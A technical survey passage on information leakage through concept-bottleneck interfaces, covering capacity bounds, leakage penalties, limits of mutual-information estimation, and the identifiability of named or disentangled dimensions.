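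An average also depends on which inputs occur, so a penalty measured on training data does not cover pictures absent from that data. By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) defines channel capacity to allow for any distribution of inputs.

The bound on the average has a worst-case counterpart. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits Gallager and Ryabko with the classical result, which for this kind of interface reads

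C = min over r of max over x of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

The capacity is the largest divergence that any single input produces when r is chosen to make that largest value as small as possible. For any other choice of r, the largest divergence is still an upper limit on the capacity, because the bound above is an average over inputs and an average cannot exceed the maximum, whatever the distribution of inputs. So a designer who keeps the divergence at or below 1.66 bits for every possible input limits the capacity to 1.66 bits. A unit clipped to the range from −3 to 3, with fixed noise of power 1, meets this condition when r is normal with variance 10. An average divergence of 1.66 bits on a test set does not guarantee the same limit for a learned encoder, because some inputs may produce a larger divergence.

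### Minimal concept bottlenecks

A penalty on all information about the input treats the labelled concept and everything else alike. Almudévar and colleagues designed minimal concept bottlenecks to penalise only I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ), the leakage in each unit. They used the same kind of bound, but replaced the fixed distribution r(z) with one that depends on the concept's true label:

I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ) ≤ E[KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))].

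For a yes-or-no concept, q is a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 3 for "yes" and on −3 for "no". The unit's noise also has variance 1, so the penalty is half the squared distance between the unit's mean and its target. This is the worked example above, with signal power 9 and noise power 1, except that the outputs are not clipped.

In the zebra example, the "stripes" unit should now output 3 for every striped animal. If it outputs 4 for zebras and 2 for tigers, the penalty is 0.5 nats for each picture. The difference could give the next part at most ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, or 0.35 nats, of information about which animal it is. The leak therefore adds more to the penalty than it can remove from the task error, if the two have the same weight. More generally, one nat of leaked information can reduce the task error by at most one nat and adds at least one nat to the penalty. In theory,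 leaking should no longer reduce the total loss once the weight γ on the penalty reaches 1.

A fixed target for each label also makes corrections well defined. A person who confirms that a tiger has stripes sets the unit to 3 and doesn't need a percentile rule. Almudévar and colleagues found that minimal bottlenecks with weak or medium penalties responded best to corrections when people corrected only some of the concepts.

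The table compares the ordinary bottleneck with the strongest penalty tried on each dataset. Leakage is again the uncertainty reduction ratio for task-related nuisances.

| Dataset | Strongest weight γ | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, penalised | Task accuracy, ordinary | Task accuracy, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 5 | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 5 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
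| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 0.3 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 0.3 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, measured leakage fell to zero and accuracy fell sharply to 24.9%, close to the 24.2% of the models that pass only yes-or-no values. Every model still predicted the concepts perfectly, so the penalty did not damage them.

Nuisances that don't help with the task were easier to remove. The share for vertical position on MPI3D fell from 7.4% to zero under even the weakest penalty, because keeping that information increases the penalty without improving task performance.

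Weaker penalties gave stranger results on the artificial datasets. With γ = 1 on Shapes3D, the model named every shape correctly even though measured leakage was only 2.5%. Models with yes-or-no values named 29.7% of shapes correctly. The γ = 1 model's interface must have contained nearly everything needed to identify the shape. The leakage score could miss this because it tests for floor colour and wall colour separately, and a unit can encode a combination of the two that reveals little about either alone.

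On MPI3D, models with γ = 1 and γ = 3 still reached 92.7% and 46.0% accuracy, although leaking should no longer have improved the training objective. Perhaps 50 passes through the data were too few to reach the best solution. Accuracy would also overstate the remaining leak if the noise was off during testing, because a difference too small to be reliable under noise can determine every answer without it.

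### Why leakage barely fell on CIFAR-10

The strongest penalty on CIFAR-10 was a tenth as strong as the one on MPI3D. At γ = 0.5, leaking a nat of information could add as little as half a nat to the loss through the penalty while lowering the rest of the loss by a full nat, so leaking could still reduce the total loss.

A heavier penalty might not have removed all the leakage, because the network predicts only about 85% of the CIFAR-10 concepts correctly, compared with 100% on MPI3D. When the network can only assign a probability p to a concept being present, the penalty pulls the unit towards 3 with weight p and towards −3 with weight 1 − p. The output with the smallest expected penalty is then 3(2p − 1), which is 1.2 for p = 0.7 and 2.4 for p = 0.9. The unit therefore passes on a graded value that reflects the details of the picture, much like an ordinary soft concept.

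Almudévar and colleagues likewise acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on highly varied data, and suggest it depends on how capable the encoder is. Their CIFAR-10 encoder had only two convolutional layers. A better encoder would leave fewer uncertain concepts, but concepts that people label inconsistently would stay uncertain.

### Penalties that raise accuracy

Galliamov and colleagues also penalise information in the concept layer, but they report that accuracy usually rises. Their training objective rewards the information that the layer's predicted concepts Ĉ carry about the answer, I(Ĉ;Y), and subtracts β times the information they carry about the input, I(X;Ĉ). A further term keeps the concepts tied to the network's earlier representation, and ordinary concept labels supervise the predictions. Each unit learns its own noise level.

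The method has two versions. The first estimates I(X;Ĉ) from batches of training examples and adds the estimate to the loss. The second replaces the information terms with prediction errors and a reward for the entropy of the concept values. It computes this entropy as the sum of the logarithms of the noise levels, so in practice the reward encourages noisier units.

On the birds, species accuracy rose in all 14 comparisons (seven kinds of model with two penalties each), by between 0.4 and 4.7 percentage points. A soft joint bottleneck improved from 70.8% to about 72.7%. On the animals, accuracy rose in only 6 of 14 comparisons, and most changes were small. The largest gain was on aPY, a dataset with 32 classes, where the better penalty raised the soft joint bottleneck's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%.

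Oracle impurity scores, which measure how well each unit predicts other labelled concepts, fell in every model on the bird data. The soft joint model's score fell from 4.7% to 2.0%, although the 4.7% matches earlier results for artificial data. The score for IntCEM, a version of concept embeddings trained with simulated corrections, fell from 8.7% to about 6.1%.

Less leakage doesn't seem to explain the higher accuracy. The independently trained hard model had the largest accuracy gain on the birds, 4.7 points, but its impurity score hardly changed, from 3.8% to 3.7%. The soft joint model's accuracy on the birds also stayed between 72.2% and 72.9% as β varied from 0.1 to 0.9. If the penalty were removing information that the predictions relied on, a ninefold increase in β should have had a visible effect.

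A likelier explanation is that noise in the concept layer reduces overfitting, as it may have done for Alemi and colleagues. Training was also short, and extending it from 100 to 1,000 passes raised the unpenalised soft joint model from 70.8% to 79.5%, a far larger gain than any penalty gave. The longer training also slightly reduced the advantage of the penalised versions.

Galliamov and colleagues offer a proof that penalised models should generalise better, but it requires β to be very small. With their 4,796 training photographs of birds, β could be at most about 0.002, even under the most favourable assumptions, but they used 0.5.

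Their evidence on corrections is also mixed. They describe accuracy rising steadily as people correct more groups of concepts in a penalised model. Yet on the bird data, one penalised model averaged 65.6% accuracy over all numbers of corrected groups, while the same design reached 72.7% with no corrections. These figures can't both describe one model whose accuracy rises steadily, because its average would not fall below its uncorrected accuracy. The unpenalised model's average was lower still, at 54.4%.

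### More compression and more leakage

Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in the trained models. The soft joint bottleneck without a penalty had a lower I(X;Ĉ) than the penalised versions, meaning it compressed the input more, but its impurity score was higher. The penalties did reduce I(X;Ĉ) for IntCEM, as intended. The estimates for the autoregressive model were too noisy to show a clear pattern.

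Leakage can be higher even when total information is lower, because the total includes information about the labelled concepts. Suppose one unit carries 0.5 bits about its concept and 0.3 bits about other things, while another carries 0.9 and 0.1. The second holds more information about the input, 1 bit instead of 0.8, but leaks a third as much. Galliamov and colleagues explain their result this way, suggesting that the unpenalised model discards useful features indiscriminately, while the penalised one keeps what predicts the answer.

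However, the estimates may not be comparable. An ordinary bottleneck is deterministic, so any finite estimate for it depends on the noise the estimator assumes, while the penalised versions have their own noise levels. A difference between the estimates could come from the estimator as much as from the models.

### Why the two papers disagree about the cost

Almudévar and colleagues penalise everything in a unit beyond its own concept, including information that would help with the task, whereas Galliamov and colleagues reward information about the answer wherever it comes from. If the "stripes" unit leaks the extra bit that separates zebras from tigers and horses from lions, I(Ĉ;Y) and I(X;Ĉ) both rise by 1 bit. The objective of Galliamov and colleagues then improves by 1 − β, which is a gain for any β below 1, and every value they tried was below 1. Their penalty discourages information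 that is irrelevant to the answer, but it doesn't remove the incentive for task leakage.

The datasets also differ. On MPI3D, the concepts determine the shape only in combination with the horizontal position, which is not one of the concepts, so removing the leak had to reduce accuracy. Galliamov and colleagues used the 112 bird concepts, which nearly identify the species on their own, so a penalty can remove a good deal of other information from the interface before accuracy falls.

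The two groups' results are much closer on the birds, where both used weights below 1. With their weakest penalty, Almudévar and colleagues got 78.3% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary bottleneck, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. Accuracy fell to 73.5% only at the strongest penalty, which also reduced leakage the most.

Galliamov and colleagues created a harder case by removing the most informative half of the bird concepts. The soft joint model's impurity score rose to 16.3% without a penalty and 13.2% with one, so most of the additional impurity remained despite the penalty. The accuracy of those models with and without the penalty would be the closest comparison with MPI3D.

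## Measuring how much information crosses an interface

If an interface has no built-in limit on how much information it carries, the only way to find out how much crosses it is to estimate the amount from samples. Such estimates can show that an interface leaks, but they are much worse at showing that it doesn't, partly because a search can miss leaks and partly because there is a mathematical limit on what samples can establish.

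### What a probe measures

A probe is a separate model trained to predict some property from the values in an interface. Suppose the property is whether a photograph shows an indoor scene, and half of the photographs do, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. On photographs outside its training data, the probe has an average surprise of 0.6 bits, where surprise is −log₂ p and p is the probability the probe gave to the right answer. The interface must then carry at least 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits about the property. No predictor's average surprise can be lower than the uncertainty that remains once the interface's values are known, so a poor probe can only make the estimate too low.

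Results on a finite test set depend partly on chance. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) gives a standard margin for this, F√(ln(2/δ)/2N), where N is the number of test examples, F is the probe's maximum log loss on any one example, and δ is the accepted chance of error. If the probe never gives an answer a probability below 1/32, F is 5 bits. With 10,000 test photographs and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.07 bits, which still leaves at least 0.33 bits.

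Counting how often each message occurs with each label overestimates the information when samples are limited. If each of 1,000 messages occurs once, every message looks like a perfect predictor of its label, even if the labels came from coin tosses. Hernández and Samengo (2019), in *Estimating the Mutual Information Between Two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples*, avoid most of this bias by relying on messages that occur more than once and checking how consistent their labels are. Their method suits labels with few possible values, but some messages must repeat, which takes about a million samples if the messages have 40 bits of entropy.

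### A probe that finds nothing

Suppose an interface passes two random binary values, and the property being measured is whether they agree. Together the values determine the property completely, so the interface carries 1 bit of information about it. Logistic regression, a common probe that adds up weighted values, assigns every case a probability of one half, so the measured information is 0 bits.

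Different kinds of probe also find different amounts of information in practice. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) removes a concept from a network's internal values and then tries to recover it with several kinds of probe. On the DIAL-Mention dataset, always giving the more common answer would be right 50.1% of the time. A four-layer network was right 52.9% of the time, and a method that looks up the most similar examples was right 57.3% of the time. On a related dataset, DIAL-Sentiment, the network did better than the look-up method, which did slightly worse than always giving the same answer. The amounts recovered are small, but using only the network on DIAL-Mention would have missed more than half of the improvement over guessing.

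Judging by the network's own outputs can be far more misleading. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) tested methods for making a classifier forget one of its classes. After four methods, the classifier correctly labelled at most 0.02% of examples from the forgotten class, yet a linear probe on its internal values recognised 70% to 83% of them. After a fifth method, SCRUB, the probe recognised 46%, close to the figure for a network retrained without the class. Evidently, a network that never learned a class can still have features that help a probe recognise it, so a positive probe result needs a baseline too.

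*PROBE* (2026) tests video generators that developers have altered to remove a concept. The test freezes the generator and adjusts a single input vector to make the output resemble reference videos. *PROBE* states that recovering the concept shows the removal was incomplete, but failing to recover it does not show that the removal worked. It attributes any recovery to information left in the generator, because only the vector changes. However, part of a recovered concept could come from the vector, since a vector optimized to encode a text can make even a random network produce that text.

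### Information that a given receiver can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the dependence on the probe part of the definition. They first choose a set V of predictors that a receiver could use. The usable information that Z holds about Y is then

I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z),

where H_V(Y|Z) is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in V can achieve given Z, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without it. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. Their example is an intercepted message in code. It has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but a reader who can't break the code gets almost nothing usable from it.

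Decoding the message increases its usable information, so the data processing inequality does not hold for this measure. This matters for bottlenecks because the inequality was the reason to trust them. Values that hold nothing usable for a linear probe may become very informative after several more layers process them.

In exchange, usable information is much easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if V is not too complex. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the measure to compare what different networks represent, partly because it is easier to estimate.

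The estimate does not cover receivers outside V, the family of predictors used to compute it. Xu and colleagues trained features to hide sensitive attributes, such as gender or age, from one family of predictors and then attacked them with others. On three datasets, the features usually hid the attribute best from the family used in training. In one case, features that hid the attribute from a predictor based on distances to training examples still let a two-layer network recover it with an AUC of 0.857.

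A trained interface is harder to measure than this because the receiver has adapted to the sender's code. For example, a probe trained briefly on CycleGAN's maps might treat the hidden photograph as noise. V should therefore include at least the actual receiver. If a claim is meant to hold after further training, V must also include the receivers that training could produce.

### Estimating the total

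A probe tests for one property, and somebody has to think of that property first. Other methods estimate I(X;Z), all the information that the interface Z holds about the input X. They train a network called a critic to give high scores to an input paired with its own interface value and low scores to mismatched pairs. For any critic T,

I(X;Z) ≥ E[T over true pairs] − ln E[e^T over mismatched pairs],

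and a better critic brings the right-hand side closer to the true value.

The last term is hard to estimate because rare pairs with very high scores can dominate an average of exponentials. Suppose one mismatched pair in a billion scores 50 and the rest score 0. The true value of the term is then about 29 nats. A sample of a million pairs will almost certainly contain only pairs that score 0, so the term will be estimated as zero and the information estimate will be about 29 nats too high.

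InfoNCE, a popular alternative, trains the critic to pick the right interface value out of a batch. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128, however much information crosses. Another estimator, NWJ, has no such ceiling, but its variance can be very large. Xu and colleagues show that even with the best possible critic, the variance is at least (e^I − 1)/N, where I is the true information in nats and N is the number of samples. For 20 nats (29 bits), getting the typical error down to 1 nat would take at least 485 million samples.

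### What N samples can certify

McAllester and Stratos proved that no estimator can avoid this kind of problem entirely. They consider any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number that is, whatever the distribution, no higher than the true mutual information at least 99% of the time. Such a procedure is a distribution-free, high-confidence lower bound. Their theorem says that, for any distribution and any N of 50 or more, the number it returns will be at most

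2 ln N + 5 nats

with a probability of at least 96%. For a million samples this is 2 × 13.8 + 5 = 32.6 nats, or 47 bits.

The proof relies on the birthday paradox. Suppose one interface sends 1,000 random bits for each input, so a million samples will show a million different messages. A second interface draws each message from a fixed list of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ random-looking ones. A million samples form about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, so the chance that any message from the second interface repeats is only about 0.3%, and the two interfaces almost always look the same. But a message from the list carries at most about 47 bits. A procedure that must not overstate the information crossing the second interface therefore can't report more than that for either one. The full proof builds a similar substitute for every distribution by keeping its most common messages and replacing the rest with a list long enough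 that repeats are unlikely.

Doubling the number of samples raises the limit by only 2 bits, and certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. The researchers also found a mistake in an earlier proof that MINE, a widely used critic-based estimator, needs far fewer samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) derives a similar limit for estimates that compare true and mismatched pairs. The paper connects this limit to a practical failure in which networks trained to maximise such estimates often represent only a few of the objects in a scene, because a few are enough to identify the true pairs.

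The theorem covers procedures that assume nothing about the data. A tester who chooses the inputs knows their entropy and can measure much more information. If the tester feeds in 1,000 random bits and a decoder reliably returns all of them, a modest number of trials will show that the interface carries 1,000 bits. Ordinary probes are also unaffected, because the properties they test for have a small, known entropy, far below the theorem's limit.

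### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A lower bound of 3 bits proves that an interface leaks, but the same bound holds for an interface that leaks 3,000 bits. A claim that an interface is safe because it is narrow requires an upper bound on the number of bits it can leak.

Samples alone can't establish an upper bound on how much information crosses an interface that passes arbitrary real numbers, because the sender could use long messages only for a kind of input that occurs once in ten million. A test on a million inputs would have about a 90% chance of including none of that kind.

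Upper bounds therefore usually come from the interface's design. For example, ten codes from a codebook of 512 carry at most 90 bits. Shannon's noise formula and the variational upper bound both require a known noise distribution, which is available if the noise was designed into the interface.

Once the possible messages are known, samples can tighten the bound. The interface can't carry more information than the entropy of its messages, and the average surprise of any model that predicts the messages is at least that entropy. Suppose a model predicts the ten codes with an average surprise of 40 bits over a million samples, and never gives a possible message a probability below 2⁻⁹¹. At 99% confidence, the margin given earlier is 0.15 bits, so the interface carries at most about 40.2 bits per input on average. For inputs unlike those in the test, the sender could still send all 90 bits.

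An estimate of mutual information can be accurate without being a guaranteed bound. McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating one variable's entropy with and without knowledge of the other variable, then taking the difference. Both entropy estimates are upper bounds, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. They compared this method with the critic-based methods on artificial data with known answers, given here in nats.

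| True information | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

The comparison makes every method look better than it would in practice, because the researchers tuned each one against the true answer. The difference of entropies had a further advantage in this column because its predictive model had the same form as the data, though a version with the wrong form did almost as well. On real text, the difference of entropies gave 55 bits for English and German sentences that were translations of each other, and −2.6 bits for shuffled pairs. The right answer for shuffled pairs is zero, so the method can be off by a few bits, which would matter when the suspected leak is only a few bits.

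### Leakage scores for concept bottlenecks

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* estimates I(y;ĉ|c) with the same kind of subtraction. It trains the same pair of classifiers as the uncertainty reduction ratio, but to predict the answer instead of a nuisance.

The researchers tested the measure on artificial data where they controlled how many input features leaked into the concept values. The estimates generally fell as the leak shrank, but the results depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. With random forests, the estimates barely changed with the leak and were often negative, although the true amount of information cannot be negative. The test checked only whether the estimates moved in the right direction, not whether they matched the true number of bits, so it supports using the measure to compare models more than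 to certify a single model.

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores. The concepts-task score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ;y) − I(cᵢ;y)] / H(y)),

the extra share of the uncertainty about the answer that the predicted concept removes, compared with the true one. In the four-animal example, the "stripes" unit leaks 1 of the 2 bits, so its score is 0.5. The interconcept score does the same for pairs of concepts. Parisini and colleagues estimate the information from the distances between neighbouring data points, a technique known as KSG.

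They checked the scores against the damage done by corrections. This damage is the accuracy a model loses, relative to a predictor trained on true concepts, when people set every concept to its true value. It can't always be predicted from the model's accuracy before correction. Two models of a set of artificial scenes had perfect concept and task accuracy, but after correction one lost nothing and the other lost 67 percentage points.

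Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated with this loss at 0.49 to 0.84, more strongly than the oracle impurity score did on every dataset. The interconcept score was slightly behind the oracle score on three datasets in Parisini and colleagues' own figures, although they say that both of their scores consistently beat it. Both new scores were close to zero for independently trained yes-or-no models, as they should be, while the oracle score was not.

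Leakage measured this way fell as the researchers increased the weight of the concept penalty, but it levelled off above zero and sometimes rose again at very high weights. Its lowest level was higher for models that pass logits than for models that pass probabilities.

The scores examine units singly or in pairs, so they can miss a code spread over several units, just as logistic regression missed whether two values agreed. They are also hard to apply to concept embeddings, because the bias of KSG estimates depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting the estimate for a single true label from the estimate for a 16-number vector would therefore be misleading. Parisini and colleagues compare embedding models only with one another. In these models, stronger concept supervision increased the information each vector held about other concepts.

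A low score may also mean that the measurement was taken in the wrong place. Skirzyński and colleagues computed both scores for four designs and got almost zero for one of them, ECBM, which predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this problem by treating any such bypass as part of the concept representation, so any information it carries counts as leakage.

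### Tests on data with known answers

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliable the estimators are, using data built from artificial distributions and real images with a known amount of shared information. It compares estimators based on neighbouring points, on critics and on generative models. Each kind beat all the others in some settings, which contradicts the common belief that the methods requiring the most computation are always best. The paper identifies sensitivity to small amounts of added noise as one obstacle. This is a problem for measuring leakage because a hidden code may consist of small differences.

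Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found conditions under which critic-based estimates are reliable. The main one is that a few underlying factors account for everything the two variables share, even if each variable has hundreds of dimensions. With 500 dimensions, they got good estimates from as few as 256 samples. Their procedure repeats the estimate on smaller subsets of the data, extrapolates to correct the bias, and flags inconsistent results.

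Leakage of a single nuisance, such as the position of an object, may well meet that condition. A code that packs many independent details of the input into an interface would not, because each detail is a separate underlying factor. The procedure might flag such a case as unreliable, but that wouldn't put an upper limit on how much information the code carries.

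## Why a named dimension may not hold what its name says

Mutual information measures how much information an interface carries about the input, but not which unit carries what. If a network mixes the values of two units in a way that a later layer can undo, the total stays the same, but the units may no longer match their names. In a disentangled representation, each dimension tracks one factor of the data, such as an object's size or the brightness of the light, so a person can name a dimension by watching what changes along it. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee such a representation, which many researchers had hoped networks would learn without labels.

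### Rotating the axes

Suppose that two independent factors determine every picture in a collection: the size of an object, z₁, and the brightness of the scene, z₂. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2),

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A scatter plot of the factors is therefore a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new variables,

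u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which are also independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Suppose one program draws a picture from a size and a brightness. A second program could take the rotated variables u₁ and u₂, rotate them back and draw the same picture. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so no number of pictures is enough to tell which one made them. A network whose units match size and brightness is disentangled if the first program is the true one and mixed up if the second is. Each rotated variable carries half a bit about size and half a bit about brightness, so neither name fits it, although u₁ and u₂ together determine both factors exactly.

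The factors don't have to be normally distributed. The proof converts each factor to its rank (the share of cases with lower values), then to the normal value with the same rank. It rotates these normal values and converts the results back. If size and brightness are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91) after the rotation, and finally (0.82, 0.18). The new values are again independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both original factors. This construction works for any two or more independent continuous factors, and infinitely many rotations work.

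The theorem rules out a method that works on all possible data. Real data may have structure that singles out the right axes, and a training method may happen to favour those axes. Such a preference is called an inductive bias, and a method can disentangle real data only if its biases suit that data.

### Twelve thousand models

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders to find out whether existing methods had suitable biases. These networks compress a picture into a few noisy values and then reconstruct it. The researchers compared six methods of encouraging disentanglement, each at six strengths, using 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets of simple pictures, such as cars and geometric shapes. They used the true factors only after training, to score the models on six measures of disentanglement.

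On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. A run with a lucky seed and a poor strength often beat one with an unlucky seed and a good strength.

A developer without labels would need another way to find the runs that disentangled well by chance, but reconstruction error and the other training losses had no clear relationship with disentanglement. The researchers also reused the best-scoring settings from one test in another. The table gives the share of trials in which these settings did at least as well as a randomly chosen model.

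| | Same dataset, new seed | Different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Same measure | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Different measure | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Choosing at random would succeed about half the time. The settings transferred well only within the same dataset, where choosing them already required labels.

These results come from six methods with one network architecture on simple pictures. They don't test the theorem, which doesn't predict how often training goes wrong. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) extended the experiment to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusion. It also found that the measures of disentanglement did not always agree with one another.

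### Information that fixes the axes

Factors are identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine them, apart from harmless changes such as their order or scale. An auxiliary variable, which is recorded alongside each picture, can make factors identifiable. Suppose each picture is labeled as taken by day or at night. Size varies equally in both, but brightness has a variance of 1 at night and 4 by day. The daytime cloud is then an ellipse, and the rotated variables u₁ and u₂ have a correlation of 0.6. A method that requires independent dimensions both by day and at night can therefore reject the rotation. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists other routes to identifiability, including sequences over time and pairs of examples that differ in known ways.

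*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) works out what several kinds of partial supervision can guarantee, splitting disentanglement into two properties, consistency and restrictiveness. A dimension meant to represent an object's size is consistent if the size never changes while that dimension is fixed, and restricted if changing that dimension alone changes nothing but size.

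Labelling size guarantees consistency but not restrictiveness. For example, a picture generator could take a size s and a second value v, both between 0 and 1, and colour the object with hue s + v, subtracting 1 if the sum exceeds 1. If v is evenly spread, hue remains independent of size, and the generator produces the right pictures with the right size labels. But increasing s to enlarge the object also changes its colour.

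Pairs of pictures that differ only in size would guarantee restrictiveness. A designer can also combine partial guarantees, because consistency for every factor implies full disentanglement. In the example, adding pairs of pictures that share a hue would force v to represent hue alone. Shu and colleagues measured consistency and restrictiveness in 864 models, each trained for only one of these properties on a single factor, and found that the two were strongly correlated. They believe this correlation led other researchers to assume that labelling a factor is enough to disentangle it.

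### Names given after training

The impossibility theorem matters most for dimensions that someone names after training. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studied concept models trained only on answers. In one task, the model receives two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the digits, but the model can answer correctly if its concepts only encode whether each digit is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, about 100,000 unintended combinations of concepts and the rule that turns them into an answer fit every example, compared with 64 if the designer supplies the rule. One model had an F1 score of 0.99 on the answers but 0.07 on the digits, even after the researchers matched its concepts to the digits as well as they could.

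A more demanding task can remove this freedom. When the model had to output the sum itself, a concept bottleneck trained without concept labels scored 0.99 on the digits. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that any model that fits the training answers perfectly has the intended concepts, apart from their order and names, if no unintended combination of definite concepts and rule also fits those answers. The proof assumes that the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine the answer, and it covers most of the designs they tested.

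Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a related result for continuous factors. If the class probabilities depend log-linearly on the factors, ordinary training on class labels recovers the relevant factors up to a linear mixture. That mixture can be a rotation, so individual units still cannot be named reliably.

Two further constraints, requiring units to be non-negative and preferring small values, can align units with factors when there are exactly as many units as factors and the factors follow exponential distributions, which are never negative. The first constraint rules out the 45-degree rotation, since u₂ is negative whenever z₁ exceeds z₂. The second rules out a unit that holds the sum z₁ + z₂. For two such factors with the same mean, the average square of a unit scaled to variance 1 is 2 if it holds one factor and 3 if it holds the sum. In simulations, units aligned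 with single factors only when both the data and the units were non-negative.

According to the same paper, if an interface has fewer dimensions than the classes depend on, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, so reducing the number of dimensions can make their contents harder to interpret.

Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding nameable dimensions in trained networks, avoid this particular problem by using many more dimensions than the original representation. They rewrite a network's internal values as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, which people then name. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained the same autoencoder several times on values from a small language model. After they matched the dictionaries of two runs, the sets of entries active on the same input overlapped by only 40%. Allowing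 entries to have negative weights raised the overlap to 63%. Another variant reached 99.7% on artificial data but only 37.5% on the language model.

They also proved that a stable dictionary is not enough, because some dictionaries allow equally accurate descriptions of the same input that use different entries. Agreement between runs is therefore only a minimum requirement, and runs could also agree on entries that match no human concept. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that labels can impose meaning on arbitrary structure, as when people name arbitrary clusters in topic modelling. It also notes that the variation in the observed cases limits what can be identified. For example, nobody can test whether sentiment varies independently of topic without cases where only one of them changes.

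A dimension's name can also describe what it detects but not what happens when someone changes it. Mueller and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most dimensions predicted only one of these concepts. The researchers then set the dimension that best matched each concept to five times its highest value in the training data and measured the effect on the other concepts. Their selectivity score divides the change in the intended concept by the total change in all the unrelated ones. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, so the side effects together were larger than the intended effect. But that total covers seven to nine other values, so a typical side effect was smaller than the intended one. Some side effects may also come from pushing the network so far outside its normal range.

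### A perfect concept with a second factor in its magnitude

The impossibility theorem does not directly cover labelled dimensions in a concept bottleneck, because concept labels are supervision. If the label records whether an object is larger than average, the rotated unit u₁ has the right sign only 75% of the time, so the concept penalty would push it towards the true axis. The remaining problem, according to Almudévar and colleagues, is that training ensures that the concept can be recovered from its unit (the unit is sufficient), but not that the unit holds nothing else (that it is minimal).

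Suppose the unit for "stripes" outputs a logit z, and the brightness of the background, b, is evenly spread between 0 and 1. The network could learn

z = 3 + b for striped animals and z = −(3 + b) for the rest.

The sign of z gives the right answer for every picture, and the magnitude gives the exact brightness, since b = |z| − 3. If half of the animals are striped, the sign carries 1 bit. A later layer that can only separate brightness into eight equal bands gets another 3 bits from the magnitude. A person looking at the probabilities would see values between 95% and 98% for every striped animal and might mistake the differences for ordinary variation in confidence.

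As in the four-animal example, a lower concept loss would not rule out the code. Starting the magnitudes at 13 instead of 3 would cut the average loss from 0.031 nats to less than 0.000003 and leave the brightness just as easy to read. The labels can correct the rotated unit's errors, but this unit makes no errors to correct. Trained soft bottlenecks also carry measurable extra information, though not necessarily in such a simple form, and a penalty on that information can discourage it.

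Correcting the concept would again change other information too. Under the percentile rule of Koh and colleagues, confirming that stripes are present sets the unit to 3.9, which the later layers would process as a brightness of 0.9, even for a picture taken at night.

One of Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for benign leakage is that each concept's representation splits into a part aligned with the concept and a residual part. The striped unit splits this way, into sign and magnitude. Someone who knew the code could correct the concept without changing the brightness by reversing the sign and keeping the magnitude. But he points out that no property of the concept values alone can guarantee that corrections work, because the result also depends on how the final stage uses those values.

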